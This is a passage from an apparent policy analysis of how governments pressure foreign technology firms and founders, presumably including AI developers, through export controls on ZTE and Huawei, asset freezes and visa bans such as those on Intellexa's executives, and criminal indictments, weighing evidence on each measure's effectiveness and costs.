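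The monitors' task was comparatively easy, though, because exports leave invoices, customs forms and shipping records, and the conduct Washington wanted to end was a small part of ZTE's business. Monitors who had to decide whether a training run was dangerous would need access to a company's most valuable secrets, and its home government could well object. China's consent matters even when the target is a company. Freifeld and Lynch (2025) reported in *Exclusive-China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* that US officials were working on a settlement with ZTE over alleged bribery abroad in December 2025, and that it would have required the Chinese government's approval.

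The same investigation makes it less clear that ZTE reformed. The latest bribery-related act that investigators found dated from 2018, so the bribery may have happened mostly under the old management. But Commerce was reviewing whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement, which would allow the United States to restore the ban.

That threat remained serious because ZTE was still buying chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. Bloomberg's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018) quoted Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, as saying on the day of the settlement, "We still retain the power to shut them down again". ZTE's business had survived. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was a record 78 billion yuan, although its profit fell by 46 per cent, according to Telecompaper's *ZTE revenues up 9% in H1 on growth in IT equipment* (2026).

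Washington gave up almost all of the seven-year ban in return for the settlement. It also gave up the claim that the ban was law enforcement, separate from trade policy, because the president had reopened the case after a foreign leader raised it. The companies that Washington punished next had a reason to ask Beijing for help before offering any concessions.

In the economic theory of the previous section, a home government can compensate its company for a penalty. Xi instead got the penalty removed, which was cheaper. This is always possible when the outside government wants other things from the home government, and the United States wanted a trade deal. It's hard to say what Trump received in exchange, because American and Chinese officials were discussing ZTE together with farm tariffs and many other matters.

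Lifting the ban was defensible, because a bankrupt ZTE could not have complied with anything and its American suppliers would have lost a customer for good. In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, the harsher a punishment is, the sooner it has to end, because it also hurts the punisher. A ban that could destroy one of China's largest technology companies was about as harsh as a measure against a company can be, so a seven-year term was never very credible. A shorter order with published conditions for ending it might have secured the same settlement without the president having to rescue the company.

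### Huawei loses its chipmakers

Huawei was a bigger target. It had been the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment since 2012. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in May 2019, saying it had broken American sanctions on Iran. In a separate criminal case, a New York jury convicted the company in November 2026.

The listing was much less severe than ZTE's denial order. Within days Commerce issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers keep existing networks and phones running, and it renewed the licence until August 2020. After meeting Xi in June 2019, Trump said American companies could sell more of their products to Huawei. Officials later approved some individual licences, including one that let Qualcomm sell 4G phone chips to Huawei.

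The 2019 rules left a larger gap abroad. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the processors for Huawei's phones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made them. TSMC used American machines and software, but that alone did not bring the finished chips under American control. Huawei could therefore keep getting its most important component. Its revenue rose in both 2019 and 2020.

Commerce closed this gap in two steps. In May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, if the manufacturer used certain American equipment or software. In August it extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, so that Huawei couldn't buy substitutes. Chip factories nearly everywhere used American tools, so a manufacturer that defied the rule risked losing access to them, which mattered more than keeping any single customer, even Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying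 Huawei in September. The rule affected manufacturers in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*.

Huawei's phone business suffered most. Its new models had already lost Google's apps in 2019, which made them hard to sell outside China, and the company was now relying on its stock of processors. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could buy chips again. The buyers included a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Revenue in Huawei's consumer business, most of it from phones, roughly halved in 2021.

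Huawei's reported revenue fell and then recovered. *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the 2025 figure.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Supply of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 859 | Entity List entry in May, but TSMC still supplies it |
| 2020 | 891 | TSMC stops in September |
| 2021 | 637 | Stockpiles and limited licences |
| 2022 | 642 | Stockpiles and limited licences |
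| 2023 | 704 | Chinese-made phone processor from August |
| 2024 | 862 | Domestic production grows |
| 2025 | 881 | Domestic production still short of demand |

If Huawei's revenue had stayed at its 2020 level, the company would have taken in roughly 730 billion yuan more over the next five years, or about four-fifths of a year's revenue. This is a crude estimate. Part of the drop reflects the sale of Honor, though Huawei sold Honor because of the controls. Huawei also grew by 19 per cent in 2019 and might well have kept growing, in which case the loss would be larger.

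In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. American officials had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 to keep it from making chips of this kind. The chip was an achievement, but SMIC's 7-nanometre process was still behind the 5-nanometre process that TSMC, the supplier Huawei had lost, had used for Huawei's phones three years earlier.

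By 2026 Huawei mattered to AI mainly as a supplier. Its Ascend chips were China's best hope for training and running AI models without Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, and Chinese developers were increasingly designing models for Ascend. But Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, said in September that the company couldn't make enough AI chips and servers to meet demand even in China. Ganglani reports that it had no plans for a full expansion abroad.

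### Why the two companies fared differently

The most obvious difference is that Huawei designed many of its own chips, while ZTE bought its phone processors from Qualcomm. The denial order stopped ZTE from buying any American goods. Huawei still needed other companies to make its chips, which proved a severe weakness in 2020, but it already had engineers who could redesign a chip for a different factory, which a company that only assembles other people's components can't do.

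Huawei also had time to prepare. The denial order against ZTE took effect immediately, although ZTE had known since its March 2017 settlement that this could happen. Huawei saw its closest Chinese competitor cut off in 2018, and was itself put on the Entity List a year later. The rule that cut it off from TSMC came another year after that, and Commerce still allowed about four months for chips already in production. Huawei used the time to build up stocks and look for other suppliers, and every month of warning probably made the eventual cutoff less damaging. But without warning, a company has no chance to comply before it is harmed.

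Beijing supported both companies. Its help for ZTE was mostly diplomatic, since no subsidy could have produced Qualcomm chips by May 2018. Huawei's problem lasted for years, long enough for industrial policy to help. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Ganglani that the sanctions had made Beijing double down on supporting Huawei as a national champion. Besides covering Huawei's losses, Beijing helped build the suppliers it needed, which does more to weaken the outside government's next threat.

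The last difference is that ZTE could do what Washington asked, which was to pay a penalty, dismiss its leaders and admit monitors. American officials also accused Huawei of violating sanctions, but they mainly feared that China's intelligence services could use its equipment for spying. Chinese laws of 2014 and 2017 require companies to cooperate with intelligence gathering. Huawei could promise not to spy, but it could not repeal those laws or prove how it would respond to a secret order. If no concession would get it off the list, Huawei had little to gain from cooperating, and finding a way round the controls was the sensible response.

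ZTE and Huawei differed on all these points, so comparing the two can't show how much each point mattered. A larger sample helps a little. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) followed 149 Chinese firms on the Entity List from 2012 to 2024 and compared their finances with those of similar firms that were never listed or were listed later. A listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a firm can cover its debts. The researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They conclude that a listing shrinks firms but on average doesn't put them out of business.

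The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first because the sample included only listed firms with at least three years of accounts after their listing, which excluded any that collapsed within a year or two. The measured losses might also be too large, because the data can't show whether a listed firm moved some of its business into a new company with a different name.

Still, these firms may be a better guide than Huawei to what would happen to an AI start-up. Before they were listed, they had on average about 640 employees and revenue of about 700 million yuan, less than a thousandth of Huawei's. Few start-ups design their own chips, and most governments couldn't afford to rescue them all as national champions. A start-up that its government regards as a champion would be closer to Huawei's position, whatever its size.

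### Persuading other countries not to buy

American diplomats also tried to limit Huawei's sales while Commerce was restricting its supplies. Under the first Trump administration, they began lobbying allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, the high-speed mobile networks that operators were then starting to build. The lobbying put pressure on the governments of Huawei's customers, so it didn't require China's government to agree to anything.

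A government has full legal power over its country's phone networks. It can tell operators which equipment to buy and send inspectors to check what is on the masts. So to keep Huawei out, the United States needed only to persuade or threaten friendly governments, over which it had more influence than over Beijing. In 2019 its ambassador to Germany warned that the United States might share less intelligence with a country that let Huawei into its networks.

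The results were slow and uneven. Australia had already barred Huawei in 2018. Britain resisted at first, deciding in January 2020 to allow Huawei into the less sensitive parts of its networks, with a cap on its share. In July it reversed itself and banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year. It also gave operators until 2027 to remove the equipment they already had. Canada, which had arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at America's request in 2018, announced its ban in 2022. Germany waited until 2024 to agree a timetable with its operators.

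American arguments about spying had not persuaded Britain to ban Huawei in January 2020. Britain reversed its position six months later, and its government cited the foreign direct product rule of May. The rule had forced Huawei to look for new chips, and British security officials said they could no longer be confident of managing the risks in its equipment. The supply cut-off had made Huawei a less reliable supplier, which was a problem even for people unconvinced by the arguments about spying. Some Conservative members of parliament were also pressing for a ban, so the rule may not have been the only cause.

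The campaign also had clear limits. Huawei was still the world's biggest supplier of wireless network gear in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China's Huawei Technologies faces racketeering trial in New York* (2026). Its largest market was China, and many countries outside the American alliance system kept buying from it. Exclusion from 5G networks took away some of Huawei's foreign sales and much of its influence over Western infrastructure, but it didn't give Huawei or Beijing a strong enough reason to stop developing the technology.

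### What the cut-offs cost American suppliers

American suppliers also lost sales when the restrictions reduced Huawei's and ZTE's own. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured these losses.

They collected the dates on which Commerce had placed Chinese organisations on the Entity List or one of two related lists, and matched them with a database of who sells to whom. This gave them 156 American suppliers with a listed customer and usable stock prices. They first looked at share prices from ten days before each announcement to twenty days after it. Over that period, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5 per cent relative to what general market factors would predict. That came to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them together.

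The researchers then compared the suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. Over the three years after a listing, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent relative to those firms, and their employment by 6.6 per cent. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks also lent them less and charged them more for loans.

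Many of these suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that were not listed. The suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with such customers than comparable firms did, and formed far fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest the suppliers feared that more customers would be listed or would pass goods on to a listed company. A measure against one company therefore also harms other Chinese companies, which have done nothing wrong and cannot end it. The suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers in America or friendly countries within three years.

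The $130 billion is a change in the companies' stock market value over a few weeks, multiplied across the sample, not money they paid out. The main estimates for revenue and jobs leave out 17 suppliers because the first listing of their customer wasn't the one that moved their share price most. The researchers say including these suppliers makes the results noisier but doesn't change the overall findings. They rule out the general tariffs of 2018 and 2019 as an explanation by comparing only firms that sold to China.

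American policymakers would worry most that lost sales lead to less investment, then to worse products and still fewer sales. So far that has not happened. The affected suppliers cut jobs, but their capital spending did not fall significantly, a point that CSIS's *Collateral Damage* also stresses.

The listed Chinese firms replaced many of their American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign companies outside the controls also sold more to them. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, sold Chinese chipmakers the machines that print circuits onto silicon for years before its government restricted the trade. Albertson and colleagues still found large losses in revenue, which is compatible with the stable number of suppliers because a firm can have as many suppliers as before and get worse or more expensive parts from them.

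These costs matter to an outside government deciding whom to target because they create domestic opposition. Trump mentioned ZTE's purchases from American companies when he defended rescuing it. To keep a cut-off in place for years, a government has to withstand complaints from domestic suppliers that lose sales, and suppliers in other countries have to comply too.

### Years of delay or a stronger rival

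People who think the Huawei policy worked can point to the years from 2020 to 2023, when the company had no source of new advanced phone processors, and to the shortage of AI chips that still limited it in 2026. Critics can point to much of what happened after 2023. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that American pressure appears to be speeding up Chinese innovation while taking revenue from the American firms that need it to stay ahead. It relies partly on a study that found that controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Albertson and colleagues cite several other studies in which Chinese firms did more research or filed more patents after a listing.

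Those studies show that companies respond to controls by trying harder, but not that they end up with better products than they would otherwise have had. A listed firm must spend money reinventing things it could previously buy, and that spending counts as research even if the result is inferior. Most of the evidence also covers 2007 to 2019, before the rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC, which was much harder to replace than most suppliers lost earlier.

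The effect of the controls is the difference between how Huawei did and how it would have done had it kept its suppliers. In August 2019 Huawei launched the Ascend 910, an AI chip that TSMC manufactured. With continued access to TSMC's newer processes, it could probably have offered better AI chips than it did, and far more of them. By that measure, the controls weakened Huawei, and they delayed large-scale production of AI chips longer than they delayed a single flagship phone.

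Huawei's strong position in China's AI industry has another cause. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to all of China. Chinese developers who would have preferred Nvidia now needed a domestic alternative, and Huawei was the leading candidate. This restriction contributed so much to Huawei's success that it would be odd to blame only the earlier measure, which cut the company off from its best factory.

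Yet the critics are right that the policy made Huawei less dependent on suppliers the United States can cut off. A Huawei that still relied on TSMC would have been a stronger company, but the United States could have stopped its production at any time with a new rule. Huawei now has Chinese suppliers for much of what it needs, and as its production grows, other Chinese AI developers will also have less to fear from an American cut-off. The policy gained time but weakened the threat of further cut-offs. That may be worthwhile if the outside government wants a few years of delay, for instance because it expects to reach an agreement or develop better safeguards in the meantime. But if it will later need the company to change its conduct, the policy is a

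 poor choice, because by then there may be little left to withhold. Commerce can still threaten to cut off ZTE, which went back to buying American chips in July 2018.

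## Freezing assets and refusing visas

A supply cut-off stops working once a company can manage without the outside government's goods. An asset freeze works through banks, which few companies can manage without, and it can target a founder as well as a company. Visa bans apply only to people and cost the outside government almost nothing. Governments have mostly used both measures in response to wars, terrorism and repression. Evidence from those cases suggests that the measures make life harder for their targets more often than they change the targets' behaviour.

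### How a freeze spreads

When OFAC lists someone, it publishes the name with details such as aliases, a birth date and passport numbers. Banks in many countries use software to check their customers and the names on each payment against the list. If the software finds a match, staff check whether it is the same person. If it is, an American bank blocks the money.

Many listed people own nothing in the United States, so restrictions on dollar payments affect them more than an asset freeze. A dollar payment from a bank in Cyprus to a supplier in the Czech Republic usually passes through accounts at American banks. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024), the ban covers transactions that only pass through the United States, so the American bank has to stop the payment.

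European law may still allow the Cypriot bank to keep a euro account open for the same customer, but the bank often closes that account too because it fears American secondary sanctions. Landlords, insurers and software suppliers worry about the same risk, and many won't pay a lawyer to find out whether they could legally continue serving the customer. Much of the harm therefore comes from businesses that have no legal duty to refuse service.

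In August 2020 the United States froze the assets of Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's chief executive. A few months later Lam said that no bank would give her an account, so her government was paying her in cash, and she had piles of it at home. Beijing supported her, but even Chinese banks didn't want to risk their dollar business for her. Her government went on enforcing the security law that had led to the sanctions.

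A bank that has no American business to lose has little reason to refuse a sanctioned customer. The United States cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from its financial system in 2012 over the bank's dealings with Iran, and the bank then became a main channel for payments between China and Iran. A Chinese AI developer with mostly Chinese customers and suppliers could probably use such a bank for its remaining foreign business.

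### What freezes have achieved

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, carried out the largest study of targeted sanctions, which covers those imposed by the UN. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker and Hudáková, 2015) reports results from it. The group divided 23 sanctions regimes into 63 episodes, starting a new episode when the mix of measures or their main purpose changed, and recorded 290 variables for each episode.

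It also judged each episode separately on three purposes. Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour. They can constrain it by raising its costs or forcing it to change strategy, even if it never gives in. They can also signal to the target and others that the target has broken an international norm.

| Rating | Coercing | Constraining | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10% | 27% | 27% |
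| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Ineffective | 80% | 56% | 43% |

For an AI project, coercion roughly means getting it to stop work or change a practice, and constraint means slowing it down. These figures suggest that an outside government will slow a project more often than it will get the leaders to cooperate, but they are imprecise because effective coercion occurred in only five episodes.

It's also hard to tell how much the freezes and travel bans contributed. The UN used measures against individuals in 73 per cent of episodes, but it embargoed arms in 87 per cent, and military force was used in 55 per cent. The five successes may have depended on those other measures. But Biersteker and Hudáková point out that the UN tends to impose sanctions in the most intractable conflicts. The data also leave out targets that gave in to a threat alone. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when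 do sanctions work?*, argue that threats are more effective than the sanctions themselves. If they are right, the 10 per cent figure understates how well the policy works.

The seven episodes most similar to restraining a dangerous technology concerned weapons programmes in Iran and North Korea, and the group rated none of them effective for any of the three purposes. Yet Biersteker and Hudáková note that many people credit the promise of suspending sanctions with helping the Iranian nuclear talks of 2013 and 2014. By then American and European sanctions on Iran were far broader than the UN's, so the better result came from pressure on the state.

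Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets are more likely to meet a narrow demand, such as handing over a suspect, than a vague one. About 40 per cent of the successes in changing behaviour came in the first year, before the target had adjusted. They also consider targets with strong ideological motives almost impossible to coerce. Some AI founders believe they are building the most important technology in history and may respond more like ideologues than ordinary exporters.

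The UN cases mostly concern governments and armed groups. For companies, the best evidence comes from Russia. *The sword and the shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2019) compared Russian companies that the United States and the EU sanctioned from 2014 onwards with similar unsanctioned companies. The sanctioned companies lost significantly more revenue, assets and staff, and the losses were larger in industries that relied on Western services.

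But the Russian state used subsidies and bailouts to shield the companies it considered strategic, such as defence firms and those of political allies. According to slides that Ahn presented at RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the hidden cost of this shielding was about 45 per cent of the total harm. Including it raised the estimated cumulative loss from 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of Russia's 2013 GDP. Ahn worked for the US State Department, which had helped to design the sanctions and had an interest in a higher estimate.

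The theory of vicarious liability predicts this compensation. The sanctioned company survives and its government bears much of the loss, so a measure against a company partly becomes pressure on the state. An authoritarian government can then pass the loss on to the public, as Ahn also warns. Shielding also complicates the comparison between companies. A sanctioned company that can no longer borrow abroad may take domestic loans that would otherwise have gone to its competitors, and if those competitors shrink as well, the comparison understates the harm. Beijing would presumably shield an AI developer it considered strategic in much the same way.

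### Whether the owners moved the Kremlin

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze the assets of many of Russia's richest business owners. Some officials hoped the owners would press President Putin to end the war. There is little sign that they did, or that he would have listened. Mikhail Fridman, a banker on the EU's list, said in March 2022 that nobody in his position could have talked Putin out of the war. Fridman had an interest in saying so, because he wanted the EU to lift the sanctions, but the war did go on for years. *The Economics of Sanctions* (Itskhoki and Ribakova, 2024) finds that even the much broader economic sanctions had mixed effects, and it does not present sanctions as a guaranteed way to end a war.

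One of the listings probably helped to separate a founder from his technology company. In June 2022 the EU sanctioned Arkady Volozh, who co-founded and ran Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Volozh resigned immediately, publicly called the invasion barbaric in August 2023, and came off the list in March 2024. He was already living in Israel, however, and may have wanted to leave the company anyway. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors whom the Kremlin accepted, and the business carried on in Russia.

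### Intellexa after the listings

Of the groups sanctioned so far, the Intellexa Consortium most resembles a private AI developer with well-known leaders. The case also predates the October 2026 sanctions on MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up accelerator, so more of its consequences are visible. Intellexa is a marketing label for a group of companies that sell spyware called Predator to governments. Several of the companies are in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. Predator gives its operator access to the messages, microphone and camera of a victim's phone. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, founded the group and controls much of it.

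The United States used most of its tools one after another. The Commerce Department put four of the companies on the Entity List in July 2023. In February 2024 the State Department announced that it could refuse visas to people who misuse commercial spyware or profit from its misuse. A month later the Treasury froze the assets of Dilian, five companies and Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies who had managed parts of the business. In September it sanctioned five more people and the Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands company that had enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Government announces additional sanctions against spyware profiteers*.

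The Treasury relied on an existing executive order against harmful cyber activity, which covers the theft of personal data for commercial advantage. The order might not cover a developer that trains a dangerous model without breaking into any computer systems. In that case the president would probably have to declare a new emergency before officials could freeze anyone's assets.

Biden administration officials said in September 2024 that Intellexa had kept selling spyware after the first freeze, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. But the business does seem to have shrunk. The security company Recorded Future, which tracks the servers that Predator's customers use, saw activity fall sharply in 2024. By June 2025 it was reporting a revival, with Predator apparently operating in more than a dozen countries, though activity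 was still below its earlier level, according to CyberScoop's *Predator spyware activity surfaces in new places with new tricks*.

That December, *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* (Vögele, 2025) found less infrastructure than a year earlier. Customers in Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Angola and Mongolia still seemed active. Visible activity by customers in Egypt, Trinidad and Tobago, and Botswana had stopped between March and June, because they had either stopped using Predator or moved to undetected servers. Vögele adds that sanctions and secrecy make it harder for such companies to get technology and technical support, so their staff may fall back on personal devices and informal suppliers.

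The sanctions may not have caused all of the decline. Journalists and security researchers were exposing Predator's servers and victims in the same months, which forced Intellexa to rebuild much of its network. Intellexa also became better at hiding, so some of the measured drop could be activity that researchers no longer see. Google's security researchers were much less impressed by the sanctions, and in December 2025 they described the company as evading restrictions and thriving. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*, they attribute to Intellexa at least 15 of the 70 zero-day exploits they have documented since 2021. These are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The count starts well before the sanctions, however, so it is weak evidence of their effect.

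The owners adapted mainly by making the group harder to trace. A Czech reporter visited the registered director of Cytrox, the developer of Predator, and found a 70-year-old pensioner who said she had never heard of the company. The ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, also followed a skincare company that Hamou had co-founded and said she had put all her savings into (ICIJ, 2025). Its website went offline soon after her listing and returned in 2025 under a Portuguese company. The new owner was a 26-year-old who had replaced the pensioner at Cytrox. The skincare company says it has only ever done skincare. The EU had not sanctioned Intellexa, so the people on the American list could still live and work there.

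On 30 December 2025 the Treasury took Hamou and two others, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi, off the list. The Hacker News (2025) noted that the announcement gave no reason. According to TechNadu's *U.S. Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Executives Previously Linked to the Intellexa Company*, the Treasury then told Reuters that the three had petitioned for removal and shown that they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Dilian and three others stayed on the list.

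Two months later an Athens court convicted Hamou, Dilian and two other businessmen over the illegal wiretapping of Greek journalists, politicians and officials. It sentenced each of them to 126 years and eight months, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in 'Predatorgate' scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026). They would serve at most eight years, and the court suspended the sentences while they appeal. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) points out that nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance. Hamou could have broken with Intellexa after the events in the case, so her conviction doesn't prove the Treasury was wrong about her.

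If the Treasury's account is right, the freeze changed the behaviour of three associates, but the founder kept his business and the product stayed on sale. Something similar happened with Volozh. A manager or financier can get a normal life back by leaving, but a founder would have to give up the project itself, so the same penalty is less likely to be enough.

An AI developer would find it harder to copy Intellexa's methods. A spyware maker needs only a small team and a few government customers who also want secrecy, while a frontier developer needs a large data centre and usually sells to the public under its own name. It could use a shell company to hide an investor or a purchasing agent, but it would struggle to hide the whole business that way.

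### Visa bans on people who can't travel

A visa ban restricts fewer people than a freeze does, because nobody risks a penalty for paying, employing or meeting the banned person. A consular officer refuses the visa, or the State Department cancels an existing one, and the airline then won't let the person board. A banned executive can usually send a colleague or join by video. By September 2024 the United States had used its spyware policy against thirteen people, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. Treasury issued fresh sanctions against entities linked to the Intellexa Consortium*. The government didn't publish their names, so investors and customers may not know about the bans.

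The policy also covers spouses and children, which may be its most effective part. An executive who seldom needs to visit the United States may still care a great deal about a daughter's place at an American university. Covering relatives is also the hardest part to defend, since the daughter has done nothing wrong.

A visa ban only takes away travel that a person could otherwise have done, and the leading people in Chinese AI are becoming less free to travel. Since early 2026 the Chinese authorities have restricted foreign travel by top AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September they extended the curbs to well-known founders and to executives of strategically important companies, according to Bloomberg's sources, as reported in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The spouses and children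 of some executives at AI and chip companies now need Beijing's permission even for a short trip.

China has also widened its general powers to stop people from leaving the country. Under rules in force since 15 September 2026, it can bar citizens from leaving if they break technology import or export regulations in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). A separate provision allows exit bans of six months to three years for people whose crimes abroad endanger national security.

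The Chinese internet regulator says the rules don't affect ordinary travellers. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Exit bans were already common. The rights group Safeguard Defenders counted some 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Most presumably had nothing to do with AI. People often discover a ban only when they try to leave.

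Beijing is trying to keep technology and talent from going abroad. It became more concerned after Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion, and it blocked the deal in April. The travel curbs leave an outside government with very little to take away. If Beijing would approve only one trip in ten, an American visa ban would block about a tenth as many trips as it would for an executive free to travel. Lifting the ban would restore equally few, so it can't serve as a reward either.

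A broad visa ban might even help the project. An engineer whom Beijing allows to attend a conference in California could stay and join an American company. Refusing the visa would keep that engineer working in China. Visa bans make more sense against executives in Europe, Israel or the Gulf, who travel freely and often have customers or investors in America.

Exit bans weaken asset freezes less than they weaken visa refusals. A freeze can still stop a foreign investor from paying a founder who never leaves China, and can still frighten suppliers. But a house in Vancouver is worth less to an owner who may never be able to visit it, so freezing it hurts them less than it once would have.

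### Punishing people without a trial

Officials can freeze a person's assets without charging them with a crime, often based on secret intelligence. Critics object that this is punishment without a hearing. The leading case began in October 2001, when a UN committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his property, as the Security Council required, and nobody showed him the evidence.

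In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had given him no chance to answer the case against him or to have a court examine it. The court held that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when carrying out UN decisions. The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept him on the list. In 2013 the court ruled for him again. It held that judges must check that at least one of the stated reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis, and the EU had produced no evidence for the allegations. The UN had removed Kadi from its own list in 2012, after eleven years, following a review by an ombudsperson. It had created the ombudsperson's office in 2009 under pressure from such cases.

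Court review makes a freeze slower and riskier for the outside government. A claim that a foreign laboratory is secretly training a dangerous model might rest on an informant or an intercepted message, and officials may drop the case rather than reveal how they know. The EU court lets officials withhold some evidence for security reasons, and they may be able to give a summary instead, but judges won't assume that the withheld evidence is sound. Winning in court doesn't always end the freeze. In April 2024 another EU court annulled Fridman's first listings because the evidence was too weak, but his assets stayed frozen under later ones.

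Even so, an outside government that wants someone to change course has a selfish reason to accept review of its sanctions list. Sanctions will persuade a target to stop only if the target believes that stopping will get them lifted. Someone listed by mistake has nothing to stop, and if such people stay on the list for a decade, others will doubt that compliance gets anyone off it. Biersteker and Hudáková report that suspending the UN sanctions on Libya helped end the 1990s dispute over the Lockerbie bombing. Libya knew it had to hand over two suspects, and the Security Council suspended the sanctions once it had done so.

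The Treasury accepts this in principle. When it listed Dilian and Hamou, it wrote that the power of its sanctions came partly from its willingness to remove people. It then removed three of them without publishing what they had done to qualify. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, told The Record that the public deserved to know what evidence showed that they had really left. The people still on the list need to know too. If removal requires resigning, selling one's shares and proving both, Dilian's remaining associates could have learned from a published decision what they had to do to regain access to their bank accounts.

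## Indicting companies and arresting executives

An indictment can do far more to a person than a sanctions listing because it can lead to prison, but it is usually slower, and fewer situations allow it. Officials can freeze a founder's assets on secret evidence, but to imprison the founder, police have to make an arrest and prosecutors have to prove a crime in court. The two best-known arrests of foreign technology executives had opposite results. After France arrested Telegram's founder in 2024, the company began giving police much more data about suspected criminals. After Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018, China detained two Canadians, and Huawei continued operating.

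### What prosecutors have to show

Hardly any country forbids building a powerful AI model, so prosecutors would have to charge a developer with something else, such as stealing trade secrets, lying to a bank or violating sanctions. An American jury, for instance, has convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets. But even a successful case may not stop a project. A developer that admits to smuggling chips, for example, can pay the fine and train its next model on chips it bought lawfully.

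The conduct also needs a link to the prosecutors' country, or its courts will have no jurisdiction. A theft from a laboratory in California clearly has a link to the United States, but links through bank payments are easier to dispute. Huawei's lawyers argued that the fraud charges against the company were not domestic and that some of the allegations were "impermissibly extraterritorial", but the case still went to trial (Stan, 2026, *Huawei's racketeering trial opens, seven years late*).

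Prosecutors need evidence they can use in court. In the United States, a grand jury or judge must find probable cause before prosecutors can bring charges. Hinck and Maurer (2019), in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, point out that courts may not admit intelligence from secret sources. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith thought it would be hugely difficult to prove the charges without revealing how Americans spied on the Chinese government.

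A foreign company can use its own prosecution to seek sensitive evidence from the government. In 2018 the United States charged two Russian companies with funding an online campaign to influence the 2016 presidential election. One of them, Concord Management, hired American lawyers, pleaded not guilty and demanded the prosecution's files, while its owner stayed in Russia. Prosecutors dropped the charges against both companies in March 2020, shortly before the trial, because Concord could have obtained sensitive evidence without any real risk of punishment. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them*, see the episode as a new difficulty for the American strategy of charging foreign hackers.

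### Charges without an arrest

Most foreign defendants in such cases never appear in court. An indictment still makes travel dangerous for them, since the United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries. The charge generally doesn't lapse while they stay away. It can also damage their reputation with banks, investors and future employers, and prosecutors can later offer to drop or defer the charge in negotiations.

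The American campaign against Chinese state hackers is the largest test of whether this is enough. It began in May 2014 with the five officers, whom prosecutors accused of stealing American companies' secrets. By the end of 2018, the Justice Department had also charged employees of a Chinese cybersecurity firm, intelligence officers, and two men it linked to a twelve-year hacking campaign for China's Ministry of State Security. According to WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?*, most of the defendants remained in China, and officials said the thefts had not stopped.

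Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, judged the campaign by its stated aims and the public record and called it "a magnificent failure". They mainly compared the harm to the defendants, who lose foreign travel and suffer some embarrassment, with the benefit to China, which gains commercial secrets worth billions of dollars and a huge collection of data on American citizens. They did not see why such small personal losses should change a decision that Chinese leaders make for the whole country.

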